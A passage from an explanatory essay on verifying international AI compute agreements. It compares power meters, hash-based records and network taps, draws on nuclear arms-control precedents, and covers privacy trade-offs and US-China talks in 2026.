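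The total is hard to measure because a chip's utilisation, the share of its maximum speed that it achieves, can be anything from below 1% to about 90%. One solution is to count the hours each chip is active, using electricity meters, and assume that the operator works efficiently. The declared work then explains

declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

chip-hours. Suppose 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, the run explains 6.9 million chip-hours, or 96% of the total. If the verifier assumes 50%, it explains only 5.6 million, and an operator who honestly achieved 40% appears to be hiding 23% of its computing. But if the verifier assumes 40% and the operator secretly reaches 50%, the operator has enough spare time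 for a hidden run of about 3×10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency.

The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the power draw. Since energy per operation depends on the type of work, the verifier may only learn that a chip did one amount of training or a different amount of inference. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a GPU that repeats the whole forward pass does the work of about four forward passes instead of three. A verifier who didn't allow for this would count about a quarter of the operations as undeclared.

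The verifier could also check whether each chip's signal matches the pattern expected from the declared work, as Kimpson did with one small model on one GPU. This could reveal hidden work even when the total looks right, unless the operator can do extra work without changing the signal.

Baker and colleagues accept that all these estimates have large error bars. They think off-chip devices are best suited to agreements in which a small undeclared share of computing doesn't matter much. That share will matter more over time, because developers need less computing to reach a given capability as methods improve. Reducing the errors might require a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

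### Backing up digital records

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, base verification on digital records instead. A computer can turn any file into a short string, called a hash, that in practice no other file will produce. The operator's equipment would send hashes of its data to the verifier as it works. Later, the operator would reveal the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Software there would check that the data match the hashes and comply with the agreement, and would release only the result.

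Harack and colleagues prefer this approach to power or heat readings because it tests the data directly. For example, if an agreement requires every model to pass a safety test before release, a sensor might show that a GPU is running inference, but not whether the model has passed.

Sensors would still be useful in a supporting role. Data on a country's electricity supply could help find data centres it hasn't declared. Cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers could detect tampering with the equipment without measuring what it computes. Power meters, electromagnetic probes and microphones beside the processors could provide further evidence that the declarations are complete. If each sensor has its own protected electronics, a cheating operator would have to defeat all of them.

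In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power data couldn't reliably identify a workload. The single-GPU experiments described earlier have since weakened that objection, at least for undisguised workloads. Sensors could therefore do more in Harack and colleagues' scheme than the group expected, although this wouldn't help with rules about what a model may do.

### Guarding the gap around network taps

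*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, who also wrote MIRI's study of shielding, describes a scheme that aims to collect evidence of every forward pass instead of using emanations to measure computing. This is because Cankaya expects that a treaty might allow only approved models or prohibit uses such as fraud, and knowing how much training a site does would be little help in checking such rules.

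The evidence comes from network taps on the cables that connect groups of servers to the outside. In each tap, a splitter made of two fused glass fibres copies the light, and a simple device hashes the data. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the data, or a way to reproduce them, and the verifier later picks hashes at random to check. Computers in a sealed room at the site then rerun the work and compare the results. If 3,000 checks find no mismatch, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, regardless of the total number of records.

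To stop the operator from bypassing the taps, the verifier would install radio and acoustic sensors around the servers to detect hidden transmitters. The sensors would send the verifier nothing except an alarm when the emissions look suspicious.

This is easier than classifying a workload, but the sensors still need a threshold because ordinary servers also radiate. A transmitter with a signal below that threshold would go unnoticed. The barriers and noise in MIRI's study are meant to limit such a transmitter to a few thousand bits per second.

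### Installing the sensors and responding when they fail

Baker and colleagues suggest using the same simple, published sensor design in every country to make the sensors acceptable to both sides. The operator could oversee manufacturing, scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and limit how much data the devices send. The verifier could use suppliers it trusts, seal the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering, and regularly inspect some of the devices. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as they do at nuclear facilities. They would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, because a meter measures only the power that passes through it.

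Cankaya doesn't expect seals to withstand a highly capable state in the near future, and so wants cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment continuously. Both sides would check samples of the sensors. Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Baker and colleagues rely on the other layers of verification to detect violations that a sensor misses. Suppose the taps miss 20% of violations and the sensors miss 30%. If their failures are independent, only 6% of violations escape both. But both may need trusted computers to analyse the operator's declarations, and a flaw in those computers could disable both layers at once. Baker and colleagues also expect that operators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. An early agreement would therefore have to rely heavily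 on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence.

Losing a sensor would do less damage in Harack and colleagues' scheme, because the hashes provide the main evidence. In Cankaya's system, a sensor that misses a hidden link could leave the taps with an incomplete record. One backup is to fill a server's spare memory with random data, then request pieces of it at short notice. If the server returns them correctly and quickly enough, it had no spare memory for a hidden model.

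A verification scheme also needs a way to handle false alarms. Cankaya would treat missing data, or data that don't match their hash, as a failed check by the operator. If the data match but rerunning the work gives a different result, Cankaya would call for an investigation, since the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. The sealed room would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. If the computers' results differ, no result leaves the room until someone finds out why.

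The two sides would have to agree in advance on how an investigation proceeds and how it ends. Otherwise, an operator could hide cheating by blaming every alarm on a malfunction, or a suspicious government could make an accusation whenever a device failed. A rigged device could also leak information through its alarms by triggering a fault on purpose to send its maker one bit, so Cankaya would also limit the number of faults.

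### Concealment rules in nuclear treaties

Nuclear treaties have sometimes instead protected signals that outsiders could already collect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the first agreements to limit American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, provided for no inspections because the Soviet Union feared espionage. They relied on national technical means, mainly satellites.

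One of those agreements was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Article XII prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or using deliberate concealment to impede them. Baker gives jamming satellites and putting nets over mobile missiles as examples of what such rules prohibit. But the article did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a roof built for ordinary reasons was not a violation merely because it blocked a satellite's view.

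Missile tests raised the problem of encryption. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, which the other side can intercept. The data help show how many warheads a new missile can carry. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where this impeded verification. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule, and the Soviet Union denied it. They could dispute this because the treaty didn't specify which measurements verification required.

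START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, was much stricter. According to Baker, it banned encryption, jamming and other ways of denying access to telemetry, but allowed 11 uses of encryption or sealed data capsules a year. The two sides also had to give each other the data from their tests.

### Could a treaty ban masking at AI sites?

A general ban on masking emanations would also ban the shielding that protects AI models from theft, and no government is likely to remove that protection from its most valuable models to help a rival's inspectors.

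A narrower rule that might work would let the operator block as much radio and sound as it liked but require it to leave slow variations in power draw measurable at the main supply.

However, operators have a legitimate reason to smooth their power draw, because large swings can damage the grid. A data centre's batteries might be there to protect the grid, to hide a training run, or both, whereas the purpose of a net over a missile is fairly obvious. A ban on "deliberate" concealment would lead to the same kind of argument as SALT II's rule on encryption.

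The exchange of test data under START I suggests a better solution. The operator could smooth its power draw for the grid but would have to provide readings from the GPUs' side of the batteries. Inspectors would no longer need to judge why the batteries were there. The rule would still require a meter inside the building, and it wouldn't cover smoothing on the chips or asynchronous training.

START I's yearly exceptions would be harder to copy. A missile test is over within an hour, whereas a training run can pause and continue later, so unmonitored periods add up. In 11 unmonitored days, the 10 MW site described earlier could do nearly four times the computing allowed by the lowest proposed limit on training runs. An exception for secret military work would therefore have to limit total chip-hours rather than days.

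### What the sensors could reveal

Companies and governments may object that a sensor detailed enough to classify a workload could also expose their secrets. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that 1,000 power readings a second from a GPU can, under certain conditions, leak data from an AI model even when the chip uses confidential computing. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used to measure electrical current took 10,000 times as many readings a second. Researchers have also used radio leakage to recover neural network architectures and count tokens. A verifier that collected such signals in full could therefore learn far more than whether a GPU was training.

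Sensors pose a further risk at military sites, whose locations may be secret. If a sensor recorded exactly when a loud sound or an electromagnetic pulse arrived, its owner could use the timing to help work out where the sensor was.

A meter that takes readings less often and covers more equipment reveals much less. A GPU that draws 700 watts accounts for 0.007% of the power at a 10 MW site. If the meter's noise is 0.5% of the reading, as in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the noise is about 70 times the GPU's entire draw. Harack and colleagues don't think aggregated readings could leak data the way fast readings from a single GPU can.

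Even so, a site meter can pick up what all the GPUs do together, which may be commercially sensitive. In the earlier example of 16,000 GPUs that take six seconds over each training step, an analyst who knew the number and speed of the GPUs could calculate that each step takes about

16,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 6 ≈ 4×10¹⁹ operations

This depends on the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens per step. The analyst couldn't separate the two without other information, but might have a good guess at one of them. The readings would also show when the run started and how often it broke down.

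Analysing the readings on site would keep most of the sensitive information in them from leaving the building. Nuclear researchers built devices called information barriers for a similar purpose. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a warhead, but its radiation spectrum can reveal its design. Cankaya describes two such devices, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses the radiation with jointly developed software on simple hardware and shows the inspector only whether the object passes. TRIS does much the same with custom-built hardware.

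A power meter could probably use the same approach. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker needs only about 60 comparisons a second and seven short spectra a minute. Very basic electronics can do this, and simple devices are easier to inspect. Cankaya notes that after three decades of work, nuclear researchers still haven't produced electronics that rival states can both trust, except for extremely simple chips. A trusted device for the far faster current probe would be much harder to build.

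The two sides could also process the same readings on separate computers instead of sharing a processor, and an answer would leave the site only if the computers agreed. The operator would compare the outgoing message with its own result and remove any variation in timing or light that might carry hidden data.

A yes-or-no answer protects secrets, but inspectors can't tell from it what caused an alarm. If the alarm was false, the operator would have to reveal more to clear itself, so an agreement should specify in advance what inspectors may examine after an alarm.

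### Better monitoring and greater exposure

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, published on the military affairs site War on the Rocks, that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. The AI tools that help a verifier detect a forbidden training run could also help it extract other information from the same data. Readings that seem harmless now might reveal a company's research schedule, or how quickly a country could expand its computing, once tools improve or someone combines the readings with satellite images and job advertisements.

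A state that fears spying will provide less data. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Daley suggests that improving the monitoring technology could therefore reduce the chances of an agreement.

The argument is strongest for detailed sensors whose readings the verifier keeps, and weaker for a slow meter, because later analysis can't recover information the meter never recorded. A site meter limited to 33 bits per second, as in the earlier example, produces at most about 130 megabytes a year, though that could still include the dates of every large training run. If the device processes its readings on site and then deletes them, future tools will have little to analyse, provided the operator can confirm the deletion.

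Daley proposes a similar requirement, called filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it collects, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system recorded, kept and disclosed. Daley doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this against a hostile state. That doubt seems fair for a fast probe on every GPU, but the guarantee looks much more achievable for a slow meter with a yes-or-no output.

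Better engineering can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismology alone didn't determine either number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests. Negotiators could have the same argument about power meters. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker caught 87% of the best-disguised simulated runs within a day, which supporters of an agreement could cite in its favor while opponents pointed to the runs it missed.

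Daley therefore recommends testing evasion methods under assumptions that both sides agree on in advance, with independent teams repeating the tests. The results and error ranges could be public even if the methods stayed secret. Opponents would then find it harder to raise a new technical objection whenever an agreement came close, though governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

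Speed also matters, because a verifier who discovers a forbidden run only after the operator has trained and copied the model is too late to prevent it. Sensors have an advantage because they work during the run, while the random checks in hash-based schemes may come much later.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In an August 2026 article, Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs and let them be monitored. The countries would do this to warn each other rather than to stop development. Both would have to value that warning more than the chance of a secret lead, and Daley acknowledges that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to join.

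On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange is due by November. A channel for reporting incidents is closer to the warning that Daley describes than to a limit on training, and doesn't by itself require sensors in data centres.

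Technical work can start before the politics is settled. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI is developing too fast to wait that long, but Harack and colleagues think some off-chip devices could be ready in as little as several months of concentrated effort.

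Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. A comparable first step for AI would be a joint trial of power meters at one or two commercial data centres in each participating country. The trial would expose few secrets and provide the recordings of real training runs that researchers still lack.
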